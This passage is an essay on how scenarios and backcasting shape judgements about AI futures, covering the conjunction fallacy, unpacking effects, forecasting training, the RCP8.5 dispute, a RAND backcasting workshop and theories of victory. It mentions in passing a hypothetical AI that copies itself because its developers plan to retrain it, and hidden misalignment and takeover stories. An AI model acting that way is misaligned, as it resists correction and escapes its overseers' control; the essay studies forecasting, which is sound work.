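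In Meissner and Wulf's experiment, students built several scenarios with a facilitator's help. Some went through the full process and others only part of it, and Crawford reports that the partial version may have reduced framing bias no more than doing nothing. An official who spends an hour reading a finished AI report has done much less than either group, so the experiment gives little reason to think that reading it will protect them from framing. The experiment better supports inviting the official to help write the scenarios.

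### Why a detailed story seems likely

Every detail an author adds to a scenario makes it less likely to come true as written, but can make it seem more likely. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge that two things are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested how adding an event to a scenario changes its judged probability, using 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average answer was 0.14 per cent. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47 per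 cent, more than three times as high, even though both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, and they judged the scenario by how coherent it was.

Readers can easily make the same mistake about AI. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI-assisted attack will shut down a national power grid by 2035, then reads a scenario in which a criminal gang does it with a stolen model. If 30 per cent of such attacks would involve a stolen model, and a gang would be responsible for half of those, the scenario has a 10 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 1.5 per cent, chance of happening. A reader who comes away thinking the chance is 15 per cent has made the mistake of rating the scenario as more likely than the broader event that includes it. The forum post *Burdensome Details* makes a similar point about stories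 of the future that include an arms race with China, asking how the storyteller knows it will be China.

Some psychologists reply that people aren't making a mistake, because in ordinary speech "probable" can mean roughly "plausible", and a story that includes a cause is more plausible. This may explain some of the results, but Tversky and Kahneman also found the error when they asked people to bet. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered $25 to anyone whose chosen sequence turned up in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one also won. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent chose the longer sequence, because it looked more like what the die would produce.

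Kahneman and Tversky proposed a related idea, the simulation heuristic: people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine a story that leads to it. In one of their experiments, students read about a mild-mannered importer under police investigation and ranked possible findings by probability. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent of students ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the researchers added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50 per cent did. Adding the motive cannot make the finding more probable, because it excludes killings for any other reason, but it gives the reader something to picture.

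AI scenarios often include motives like this. For example, a company hides a failed safety test because a rival is about to release its own model, or an AI system copies itself because it has learned that its developers will retrain it. Such details can help show whether an outcome is possible and what might prevent it. They aren't evidence of how often it would happen, and a skilled writer can make almost any outcome easy to imagine.

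A detailed scenario can be improbable even if its main event is likely, because the same event could come about in many other ways. Showing that one AI takeover story is improbable therefore tells us little about the chance of a takeover. If there are ten independent routes to a serious AI accident and each has a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. People tend to underestimate this kind of risk because no single route makes a convincing story. They tend to overestimate the chance that their own projects will go to plan, because one smooth sequence of steps is easier to picture than the many possible delays.

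### Why a longer list seems likelier

People also judge an event to be more likely when someone names the specific ways it could happen, and less likely when someone names the alternatives. Tversky and Derek Koehler made this unpacking effect part of a general account of probability judgement in *Support Theory* (1994).

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested the idea by describing a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for two diagnoses and for "none of the above". The other half were given the same list with three more diagnoses added. The first group gave "none of the above" an average of 50 per cent. The second group gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent, though together these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of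 the above". The probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31 per cent in the first group and 16 per cent in the second.

In Tel Aviv, 52 expert physicians read about a man who had just had a heart attack, and each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes. The averages were 14 per cent for dying in hospital, 26 per cent for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55 per cent for living between one and ten years, and 69 per cent for living longer. Only one of these outcomes could happen, but the averages add up to 164 per cent. When the researchers asked medical students about just two outcomes, surviving or dying in hospital, the averages added up to 99 per cent. So people overestimate an outcome when the alternative is several possibilities that nobody has listed, rather than exaggerating whatever they are asked about.

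The effect also carried over to decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students the same case of fever and headache, with a note that many diagnoses were possible. Twenty per cent recommended a brain scan when the note listed only sinusitis as an example, compared with 32 per cent when it also listed four more serious conditions.

The unpacking effect suggests that readers of the 2026 British scenarios will give misalignment too little weight, because it shares an axis with other topics while job displacement has its own. An author could produce the opposite distortion by describing five ways to lose control of an AI system and only one way to lose a job. A higher estimate after reading isn't necessarily worse, because unpacking can correct for a real danger that readers had overlooked. But the estimate would also rise if the author had only divided up a danger that readers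 had already taken into account.

### When scenarios confuse the better forecasters

Philip Tetlock collected experts' predictions about politics and economics for almost twenty years, and in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he also reported how scenarios changed those predictions. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes an exercise that Tetlock ran around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec. When Tetlock simply asked whether Canada would break up, the experts' probabilities added up to 1, as they should. He then had them consider many branches, with different combinations of election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of bitterness. The probabilities for the branches added up to 1.58 on average.

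The exercise had the worst effect on the experts who were usually the most accurate. Tetlock called them foxes, because they drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily, while hedgehogs explained everything with one big idea. The foxes' probabilities added up to 2.09, perhaps because they could imagine how almost any branch might happen. Tetlock then asked people to adjust their numbers to add up to 1, but the foxes didn't return to their original forecasts, and their accuracy fell to about the hedgehogs' level.

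For AI, the people most at risk may be the open-minded readers that scenario writers most want to reach. Still, Tetlock was asking experts to put probabilities on the branches, which writers of exploratory scenarios usually tell readers not to do. His result is a good reason to follow that advice, but it doesn't show that scenarios are useless for finding weak points in a plan. Crawford also notes that Tetlock had some success with another kind of scenario. Having experts imagine how past events could have turned out differently seemed to reduce hindsight bias, their tendency to remember having predicted what happened.

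### Training that did improve forecasts

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues, 2014) provides the best evidence that working with scenarios can make people more accurate. In the tournament's first year, from September 2011 to April 2012, the researchers randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The forecasters then estimated the chances of events such as the Italian prime minister leaving office before a certain date.

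The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. It runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2. Someone who says an event is 90 per cent likely scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it doesn't.

Scenario training improved accuracy over no training, and probability training improved it more, but the differences were fairly small. For people who worked alone, forecasts in the first week of a question averaged a score of 0.44 without training, 0.41 after scenario training and 0.40 after probability training (lower is better). In the middle of the period a question was open, the scores were 0.40, 0.40 and 0.36. The researchers dropped scenario training from the second year's experiment, and probability training again did better than no training.

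The forecasters in the tournament did not read stories, so this result conflicts less with Tetlock's earlier one than it seems to. The course taught them to think of new futures and to use decision trees. It also warned them not to predict too much change or let the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 1, which was the mistake Tetlock's foxes had made. Collins adds in *Better forecasting* that scenario training covered examining assumptions, identifying the forces at work and considering best and worst cases. The result therefore supports teaching people to reason about alternatives, but it provides very little evidence about the effect of giving them five polished narratives.

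The questions were also open for only 102 days on average, and forecasters could keep updating their answers. A reader estimating whether AI systems will run most research laboratories in 2035 has no such regular opportunities to correct their estimate.

### The dispute over RCP8.5

The clearest case of people coming to expect an extreme scenario is in climate science. In 2011, researchers published four pathways for greenhouse gases up to 2100, so that climate modellers would all work from the same inputs. The highest was RCP8.5, named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it would produce by the end of the century. RCP8.5 combined a large population, slow income growth and modest technical progress with no climate policy. Its developers described its emissions as high compared with other scenarios of the time.

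Many scientists, officials and journalists nevertheless came to call RCP8.5 "business as usual" and presented its results as what would happen if governments took no further action. It was the only one of the four pathways without a target for limiting emissions, so it was the natural choice as a baseline. Modellers also had a reason to use it, because the effects of strong warming are easier to tell apart from the random variation in a climate model.

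In *Nature* in 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to presenting RCP8.5, a worst-case scenario, as the likely outcome. RCP8.5 leads to almost 5°C of warming by 2100 and requires about five times as much coal use as today, which is more than some estimates of recoverable coal. Policies already in place pointed to roughly 3°C. They argued that treating the worst case as likely makes cutting emissions look harder than it is and can encourage defeatism.

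Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 later that year. They calculated that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1 per cent of the scenario, and that it was still the best match for the emissions expected up to the middle of the century under current and stated policies. They thought people planning for the next few decades should keep using it. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on very uncertain estimates of emissions from land use, and that emissions from fossil fuels were already heading for a lower path.

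Other defenders accept that the emissions are unlikely but want to keep the scenario as a stress test. Thawing permafrost, or a climate more sensitive than expected, could cause similar warming from lower emissions. They also point out that the world moved away from RCP8.5 partly because solar power became cheap and governments took action, so including the scenario in 2011 was reasonable. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave such high emissions a low likelihood, given recent changes in the energy sector, but still used a scenario of this kind to study very high warming. The highest scenario for the next round of climate modelling has lower emissions.

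I think the critics are right that "baseline" was a poor label for RCP8.5, but I agree with the defenders that the scenario was useful as a stress test.

AI scenarios that leave out new policy, as the British ones do for the UK, are the most open to the same misreading, because readers soon take "if the government did nothing new" to mean "what will happen". RCP8.5 fell out of favour because of evidence about coal, solar power and policy, so its decline alone is no reason to dismiss Take-Off. Evidence about AI could make an extreme scenario either more or less likely.

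### Remedies with evidence behind them

People commit the conjunction fallacy much less often when they think about numbers of cases and estimate the parts first. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five per cent gave the second group a higher figure, which is impossible. The error rate fell to 31 per cent when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, and to 25 per cent when the question was about 100 men instead of percentages. With both changes it was 11 per cent. Someone reading an AI scenario can do the same by imagining 100 possible futures and estimating how many include the theft of a leading model, then in how many of those the thief uses it in an attack.

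Good evidence also supports probability training, at least for short-range questions. Mellers and colleagues taught people to average several estimates and to look for a reference class, a group of similar past cases that shows how often something happens. Suitable past cases are hard to find for a take-off in AI capabilities, but easier to find for many steps in a scenario, such as how long governments take to agree a treaty or how often companies lose valuable secrets.

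Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. Their experiments show that listing the alternatives changes people's estimates, but not that the new estimates are more accurate. There is mixed evidence on a stricter version, in which people give a probability to every possible outcome. Haran found that people gave better ranges after doing this when it made them consider values they hadn't thought of. Hu and Simmons (2019) expected a similar benefit, but in ten studies of predictions about sports games and other people's preferences, the exercise usually made overconfidence worse, apparently by reinforcing what people already believed.

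Making the probabilities add up to 100 per cent removes a contradiction, but Tetlock's foxes show that it doesn't necessarily restore accuracy. It is safer to write down a forecast before reading the scenarios and compare it with a second one made afterwards. Nobody has shown that this prevents the bias, but readers can see how much their forecast changed and consider whether they changed it because of new facts or just a good story.

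## Working backward from a desired AI future

Backcasters don't have to estimate how likely their future is, so they avoid several errors that scenarios cause in forecasters. But their results depend heavily on the end state they choose. If that end state is vague or leaves out a danger, careful work on the steps toward it won't fix the problem.

### The five steps

Researchers use the word "backcasting" for many different procedures. Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024), in *Consolidating backcasting*, counted 753 papers on the subject up to 2022, and concluded that the name alone tells a reader very little about a study. Most versions include roughly these steps:

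1. Choose an end state and specify it closely enough that people could tell whether the world had reached it.
2. Test whether all the parts of the end state could exist together.
3. List the preconditions.
4. Order the preconditions backward to the present, asking of each one what had to happen before it.
5. Name the actions that have to start soon, and who must take them.

In the charitable foundation's 2035, no company releases a leading AI system before an independent inspector has cleared it. This leaves "leading" and "release" undefined. A company could comply while keeping its most dangerous system unreleased and using it to run its own research. To rule that out, the foundation would have to write "releases or uses internally", which changes the preconditions, because inspectors would then need access to companies' own computers while the work is going on. Numbers make an end state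 easier to specify. One Swedish project started from a 63 per cent cut in greenhouse gases from Swedes' transport between 2018 and 2035. AI safety has no unit equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide, so its backcasters have to define their words more carefully.

An end state should also leave out the means of reaching it. *Walking together by asking questions* (Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg, 2026) gives an example from energy, where ending fossil carbon emissions is an end and switching from oil to biofuels is a means. A United Nations AI agency is also a means, and a group that includes it in its end state will not consider whether something else would work better.

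In the version that Höjer and colleagues developed, the team also checks early on whether ordinary planning would be enough to reach the goal.

The consistency test in the second step can be simple arithmetic. Suppose companies release 200 leading systems in 2035, and a team of five inspectors needs eight weeks to clear each one. That is 8,000 inspector-weeks of work, enough to occupy 200 inspectors for 40 weeks each. The foundation could imagine training that many. But 2,000 systems would require 2,000 inspectors, and if companies update each system every month, an eight-week test will finish after the system has changed. The end state then requires slower releases, faster tests or AI systems that do most of the testing, and in the last case somebody has to check the testing systems as well.

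For the third and fourth steps, the Government Office for Science offers a worksheet, *Backcasting* (2024), for a workshop of about four and a half hours. Small groups compare the present with the preferred future under political, economic, societal, technological, legislative and environmental headings. They then build a timeline from the preferred future back to today and mark the events without which that future can't happen.

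Working backward gives each step a deadline. The foundation's backcast allows legislators two years to act once the tests are ready in 2031. If they need five, the tests have to be ready by 2028, and training should have started in 2024 instead of 2027. The foundation would then have to speed up some of the steps, run some at the same time, or give up the 2035 target.

In the fifth step, participants use coloured dots to sort the critical events by whether they control them wholly, partly or not at all. For events they can affect, they discuss who gains, who loses, what stands in the way and what to do first. For the rest, they identify who is in control and how to influence those people. The foundation, for example, can pay for training but can't pass a law. A group may well find that its preferred future depends on events it can't influence, which is a valid result according to the worksheet.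 A small AI safety organisation will probably get this result fairly often.

Naming who should act doesn't ensure that they will, either. Kishita and colleagues describe a Dutch project on sustainable food that involved government, business and campaign groups and ended with a workshop on implementation. The project influenced other researchers, but its only practical results were proposals.

The British worksheet allows thirty minutes to present a preferred future developed beforehand, and no time to test it. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) advises groups to explore a range of possible futures first, so that the one they choose doesn't simply extend the present. It also warns that backcasting does little to encourage divergent thinking, and that people can be too optimistic even when they work backward. Groups therefore need to do most of the imaginative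 work on the preferred future before the workshop begins.

### A workshop on AI in 2045

On 12 June 2024, RAND and the Long Run Institute (LRI) held a one-day backcasting workshop in Washington on AI, with LRI staff supplying the history. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the workshop as a pilot. The 12 participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, officials and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had some connection with RAND or LRI. The organisers set aside existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse, and asked how powerful, widespread AI could lead to a future that most people would want.

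Backcasting is easier with people who already share a goal. For an earlier study, RAND researchers brought together people committed to ending all road deaths in the United States. The AI group had no shared goal and no time to develop one, so the organisers supplied two visions of human flourishing in 2045.

The first, Rising Choir, came from a competition run by Existential Hope, a project that collects positive visions of the future. In it, an open-source AI tool called V.O.I.C.E. gathers the opinions of billions of people, who decide directly on everything from drinking fountains to treaties. Humanoid robots, about two per person, do more than 95 per cent of daily tasks. RAND staff wrote the second vision, The Singularis, as a less decentralised alternative. In it, people with AI enhancements live happily alongside people without them, AI systems allocate resources, and everyone works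 ten hours a week.

Each group received one vision. The participants imagined that they had written a bestseller in 2045 about how AI, to everyone's surprise, had made that vision possible. They had to explain what people did between 2025 and 2030, what happened next, and which surprises helped or got in the way. After an hour, a journalist who covers AI interviewed a spokesperson from each group about the "book".

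Over lunch, LRI staff presented three cases from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The first was about machines that replaced workers, including the power looms that helped cut British handloom weavers' real wages by more than half between 1806 and 1820. The second was about investment booms and crashes around new technologies such as electricity, and the third was about monopolies and how governments responded to them. The groups then revised their stories.

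The discussions changed after lunch. In the morning, the Rising Choir group mostly criticized its scenario. Participants doubted that a tool like V.O.I.C.E. would give enough weight to expert knowledge, or that countries with different rules on data and speech would all accept it. In the afternoon, they discussed how institutions built in the twentieth century might have to change, and how people had sometimes managed complicated shared problems without a central government. The Singularis group began with a fairly familiar path, in which patients demand AI implants for chronic illnesses, regulators approve them, and the treatments gradually become enhancements. After lunch, it turned to regulation, investment and the shortage of AI expertise in government.

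In the final session, participants expected a few companies to gain great economic power, and thought existing antitrust law might be too slow to stop them. They worried that government could not regulate AI well because so many experts worked for the largest firms. They wanted countries to develop rules together instead of through separate bilateral deals.

Lempert and colleagues think the history broadened the discussion. That is plausible, but the groups also had a second hour with the same scenario after airing their objections and hearing from each other, so they might have moved on without any history. The choice of cases could have influenced the conclusions too, since a group that has just heard about monopolies is likely to talk about them. But the choice of cases can't be the whole explanation, because the Rising Choir group had already mentioned before lunch both the dominance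 of large technology companies and America's limited role in international bodies.

The organisers made no formal evaluation. For future workshops, they suggest surveying participants before and after, analysing the discussions, and comparing workshops that include historical cases with workshops that don't. The comparison would be the most informative, provided that the groups without history got an equally long second discussion. Giving some groups a different history would also be useful, since the same participants might have proposed inspections and arms control after a lunchtime talk on nuclear weapons.

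### Theories of victory

Some people who work on AI governance start from a much narrower end state, existential security, in which existential risk from AI is negligible and stays that way for a very long time. They combine it with a strategy for reaching it to form a theory of victory, an idea borrowed from warfare. This end state doesn't specify anything about robots or working hours. People would still have to decide what kind of future they wanted, and a good theory of victory leaves them free to do so.

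The standard is high because small risks add up. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a thousand years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. An end state with a constant annual risk and an expected life of 500 years has about an 18 per cent chance of failing in the first century. A claim that the risk is "negligible" should therefore include a probability and the period it covers.

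Three theories of victory come up often:

| Theory | End state | Preconditions | What could ruin it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | No one develops AI beyond an agreed limit | Near-universal agreement; international control over computing power | Cheating; better algorithms that need less computing power |
| AI "leviathan" | One well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, stops anyone building a dangerous rival | Reliable alignment; a decision about whom the system serves | Hidden misalignment; a mistake that nobody can reverse |
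| Defensive acceleration | Defensive uses of AI stay ahead of offensive ones | Public money and rules that favour defence; a way to tell which technologies will help defenders | Companies that follow profit; "defensive" technologies that help attackers |

These end states can look different once they are specified more fully. Many supporters of a moratorium have large data centres in mind. If researchers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power, a permanent moratorium might eventually have to cover personal computers too. Someone could reasonably support twenty years of controls on data centres, to give alignment researchers time, but reject a permanent moratorium. The two policies need separate backcasts, because the backcast for temporary controls has to include whatever makes it safe to lift them.

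The first two theories have precedents from the early nuclear age. Some scientists wanted international control of atomic weapons, while Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States could use its temporary monopoly to force other countries to disarm. Neither plan succeeded, but governments later slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and reduced their stockpiles. A backcast can therefore identify steps worth taking even if it fails as a whole.

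Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues earlier tried to describe success in six short stories about the arrival of transformative AI. They imagined advanced voice assistants and driverless cars in common use in 2040, which shows how early they were writing. In one story alignment turns out to be easy, and in another the first powerful system is aligned by luck. In the other four, success depends on many overlapping safeguards, a disaster that leads to strict regulation, cooperation between the United States and China, or a government project with such a long lead that it can spend heavily on safety.

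For each story, the team listed "catalysts" that would make it more likely. Overlapping safeguards need audits, whistleblower protection, and red teams, which look for ways to make a system fail. Cooperation between the United States and China needs treaties, diplomacy, and some way to monitor computing power. The team called several of the stories unlikely. The story that depends on luck is the weakest as a plan because nobody can arrange luck, although people could prepare for what to do after it.

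Readers found gaps that a stricter backcast might have exposed. In the disaster story, an AI system at a finance company crashes the stock market, and governments respond by restricting advanced AI in general. One reader objected that governments would be more likely to regulate AI in finance and leave companies free to build more capable models. Another asked what would happen if bad actors built the first aligned system, or if well-meaning people built it and didn't know what to do with it. The team accepted this as a fair criticism.

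A third reader asked whether any of these successes would last. A team member replied that the most realistic outcome was a mixture of approaches that never felt fully stable, like the situation with nuclear weapons today but worse, which is far from existential security. If the reply is right, existential security may be an unreachable end state, and a backcaster who settles for less has to say how much risk is acceptable and for how long.

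### Does the end state decide which risks appear?

The RAND participants worried about monopolies and a government without experts, while theories of victory draw attention to misalignment, cheating on treaties and irreversible mistakes. Both started from a goal, so the difference probably comes from the end states they chose. Backcasters look mainly for dangers that could block their goal, and a monopoly threatens shared prosperity much more than human survival.

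This is a loose comparison, though, since the people, instructions and background reading also differed. The workshop provides a somewhat better test, because two groups used the same method on the same day with different end states. In Rising Choir, AI has never become AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at almost any mental task). In The Singularis, existential AI hazards are among the struggles society still faces. If the end state alone determined what a group discussed, the Singularis group should have spent some time on those hazards.

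In the published account, that group discussed existential risk only in connection with lobbying. Participants said that scientists had signed open letters about the danger and that large companies had then proposed licensing rules that might mainly protect them from competitors. The scenario mentioned the hazards in only a few words, and the organisers had told everyone to concentrate on how things could go well. The organisers' instructions seem to have influenced this discussion more than the scenario's text did.

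The end states did influence other topics. The Rising Choir group talked about data ownership, free speech and social media, which all matter to a worldwide voting tool. The Singularis group asked who would get enhancements, who would decide, and what would happen if criminals got them. Each vision had one group, so some of the difference could be due to who was in it, but it's hard to imagine the groups swapping topics.

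All three theories of victory in the table aim at existential security, but planners working toward a moratorium have to worry about secret data centres, while those working toward a leviathan have to worry about alignment and the abuse of power. The end state defines what counts as failure, but the failures to guard against also depend on the route, so a group that considers only one route will miss the dangers on the others.

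Whether a scenario is developed backward or forward seems to matter less. The RAND participants started from a fixed ending but told their stories forward from 2025. Hobbhahn and colleagues also told theirs forward, and their catalysts include treaties, control of computing power and government support for safer technologies, much like the preconditions for theories of victory. Working backward is useful for finding deadlines and missing steps, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason one backcast includes misalignment and another leaves it out.

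A proper test would randomly assign groups to one of two end states and to working either forward or backward, and give every group the same briefing. Researchers could then count the risks each group named. They would need several groups for each combination, because people in the same discussion influence each other. *AI 2040* allows a rougher comparison, since the same team has also written a predictive scenario. Until a proper test is done, anyone who commissions a backcast should treat the end state and the briefing as decisions about which risks people will study.

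### Whose end state?

People disagree about what a good future with AI would be, and this affects what they see as a danger. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three camps: a problem statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity; a manifesto by the technology investor Marc Andreessen; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm AI does to marginalised communities. The paper examines what future each text described, whose interests it favoured, what role it gave to science, and how much of the future it presented as still open to change.

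| Text | Desired future | Main danger | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Humanity survives and can halt AI development | Superhuman AI with aims of its own | Governments, acting together |
| Andreessen | Abundance through rapid growth | Stagnation and regulation | Entrepreneurs in free markets |
| DAIR | Technology meets communities' needs, and they can refuse it | AI that deepens existing inequality | Affected communities, as paid partners in research |

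Each of these could be the start of a backcast, though none is one itself. A global "off switch" for AI development would be a precondition in MIRI's version and an obstacle in Andreessen's. DAIR's version would need ways for communities to reject harmful systems, but these alone would do little to stop a company from secretly building a superhuman one. A workshop that adopted any of the three end states would produce a list of risks that the other two camps would consider incomplete or even harmful.

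Part of the disagreement, however, is about facts. MIRI might welcome the abundance Andreessen envisions if it thought humanity would survive the attempt to reach it. The two differ over what superhuman AI would do, and choosing a fairer group of participants won't settle that. Resolving their disagreement requires evidence and forecasts as well as a discussion of values.

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three texts present the future as almost fixed unless people adopt the proposed remedy, and that this narrows the choices policymakers consider. This is a useful warning for backcasters, who can easily confuse one path to a goal with the only path. But "unless governments stop this, disaster will follow" is a conditional prediction, and it may be correct. Someone who thinks it leaves out good options has to show what those options are. The study is also small. Its DAIR text is mainly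 about how to do research, so it can't be expected to cover every danger DAIR's staff care about. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their work a snapshot and leave open how such visions reach policymakers.

At the RAND workshop, early-career AI professionals and RAND staff wrote the end states, and the participants who worked on them came mostly from the organisers' networks. Lempert and colleagues recommend letting participants write their own scenarios next time and inviting a wider range of people, including members of marginalised communities. Saglietti and colleagues add that backcasters should say openly who is supposed to make the change and for whom, since a group can otherwise plan a future for people who would object to it.

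Another response is to choose an end state that people with very different ideals could accept. Existential security comes close, because nearly everyone wants humanity to survive and keep its options open, but pursuing it can still favor some people's interests over others'. A moratorium would delay any medical treatment that depended on more powerful AI, and patients who need that treatment might accept more risk. People who already suffer from AI surveillance might reasonably ask why their problem has to wait. A narrow end state makes agreement easier partly because it postpones such conflicts.

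### Signs of a badly specified end state

A facilitator writing for the Association of Professional Futurists describes group backcasting as usually chaotic. Participants disagree about what success means, use the same words for different things and skip whole steps. A simple precaution is to have each person write down, before the discussion starts, a future that technically meets the goal but that they would consider a failure. If the goal is "safe AI", one person might describe a perfectly obedient system in the hands of a dictator, and another a harmless system that nobody can afford. The group then knows what it still has to specify.

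Some end states also cover the hardest work in a single sentence. In Rising Choir, regulation and technical limits have kept AI from becoming AGI. If AGI is otherwise possible by 2045, somebody has to enforce that limit on every company and government for two decades, which is close to a full moratorium. This enforcement belongs on the list of preconditions, with dates and responsible people. In The Singularis, existential hazards remain, with no explanation of what keeps them under control.

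Large numbers in a scenario are worth checking with a quick calculation. Participants were right to question Rising Choir's world economy, which is twenty times as big as before. If that growth takes twenty years, it averages about 16 per cent a year, while an economy growing at 3 per cent wouldn't quite double in that time. Advanced AI may make such fast growth possible, but the growth would bring enormous changes in employment, energy use and military power, and the rest of the scenario has to fit with them.

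The facilitator at APF also complains that some groups describe the end state as if it had always existed, leaving out who maintains it and what happens when it comes under strain. It helps to imagine the following year, 2036, when a company might refuse an inspection or a new government might cut the inspectors' budget. A well-specified end state includes some way to survive such events.

A desired future in which nobody loses is also suspicious. The British worksheet includes a question about who would lose out, or feel that they had, from each critical event, and the same question applies to the end state. In the foundation's 2035, companies lose the freedom to release products when they like, and countries with few inspectors may wait longer for new systems. These companies and countries are the most likely to block the plan, so a backcast that leaves them out will probably underestimate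 how long the plan takes.

Finally, an end state may describe the present with one problem removed. The foundation imagines companies in 2035 finishing an AI system, submitting it for inspection and then releasing it, much as they might have done in 2026. By then, systems may learn continuously while people use them, so there would be no finished version to inspect. If so, the foundation will have spent nine years working toward an inspection process that no longer suits the systems in use.

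## What research shows about planning from a goal

People who spend a day working back from a future they want could easily become too hopeful about reaching it. Psychologists have tested this mainly on students with essays to finish. Planning backward made the students less optimistic about when they would finish, but it may also make people more confident that they will succeed. Climate modelling provides evidence on a much larger scale, where a fixed goal led to plans that relied on an untested technology. This did not require anyone to be optimistic.

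### Why plans run late

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, even when they know that similar tasks took longer. Kahneman and Tversky described it in 1979, and psychologists have since found it in schoolwork, office work and household chores. People tend to base their estimates on a plan that goes smoothly.

People estimate the amount of work in a project better than they estimate when they will finish it. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) followed 125 people who completed a project of their own, such as renovating a bathroom or writing a report. On average, they predicted 17.4 hours of work and did 17.3, but they expected to finish 3.25 days before their deadline and finished 2.15 days before it. They misjudged the interruptions, competing demands and procrastination that would keep them from working. A team planning safety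 tests for AI systems could likewise correctly estimate that its tests will take a year of work to write and still finish two years late, because it did not allow time for hiring, legal agreements and getting access to unreleased systems.

### People disregard their own worst case

Making planners imagine things going badly didn't work as a remedy when Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) tried it in several ways in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*.

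In the first experiment, 81 students each described how they would complete an assignment due within three weeks. Some wrote a best case, some a worst case and some a realistic account. The realistic accounts included an average of half a problem each, while the worst cases included almost six. Students who wrote a worst case said that if it came true they would finish 0.7 days after the deadline. But when the researchers asked when they would really finish, they said 1.4 days before it, about the same as the other students. On average the students finished almost exactly at the deadline, and a fifth of them missed it, though none had expected to.

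Perhaps the worst cases were too extreme to take seriously. In the next experiment, students wrote three different accounts of how the work might go, without being told to make any of them pessimistic. The third account was very accurate on average. It implied finishing 0.94 days early, and the students finished 0.98 days early. But their final predictions, at 1.79 days early, stayed close to the first account. In a third experiment, writing the worst case before the best case made no difference.

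The last two experiments help explain why. Researchers asked students to write either an optimistic or a pessimistic scenario about filing their tax returns, and to make it either plausible or implausible. Even a plausible pessimistic scenario had no effect on when the students expected to file. Then 98 other students each read one of these scenarios and predicted when its writer would file. On average, readers of optimistic scenarios predicted 21.6 days before the deadline, and readers of pessimistic ones predicted 6.4. So people can use a pessimistic scenario when predicting someone else's behavior. Newby-Clark and colleagues conclude that people are motivated to disregard bad news about their own plans. The writers also knew more about their own circumstances than the readers did, which could account for some of the difference.

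But the readers weren't more accurate. Where the researchers could check, readers of optimistic scenarios were about nine days too hopeful, and readers of pessimistic ones were about seven days too gloomy. An outsider who reviews a plan has no stake in it, but may rely too much on whichever scenario the planners provide.

If the same thing happens in backcasting, a group can't protect itself just by writing a bleak scenario and then returning to its plan. The charitable foundation's staff might write a convincing scenario in which legislators take five years to give inspectors their powers, and still allow only two years for that step in the backcast.

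### Planning backward makes people expect to finish later

Project managers have long recommended planning backward from a deadline, but Wiese and colleagues found no earlier experiments on whether it helps people predict when they will finish. They ran four experiments, in which they randomly assigned people to list the steps of a task from last to first, from first to last, or with no instruction about direction. Everyone then predicted when they would finish. The table shows how much time, on average, people expected to have left before the deadline.

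| Task | People | Backward | Forward | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting ready for a date (imagined) | 232 | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Writing a 12-page paper (imagined) | 136 | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| Own project, due within a month | 147 | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| Own project, due within two weeks | 187 | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

In all four experiments, backward planners expected to finish later. The average effect was fairly small, about 0.39 standard deviations, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if starting from the goal simply made people hopeful. Across the experiments, backward planners also anticipated more obstacles and were more likely to say the exercise had made them think of something new.

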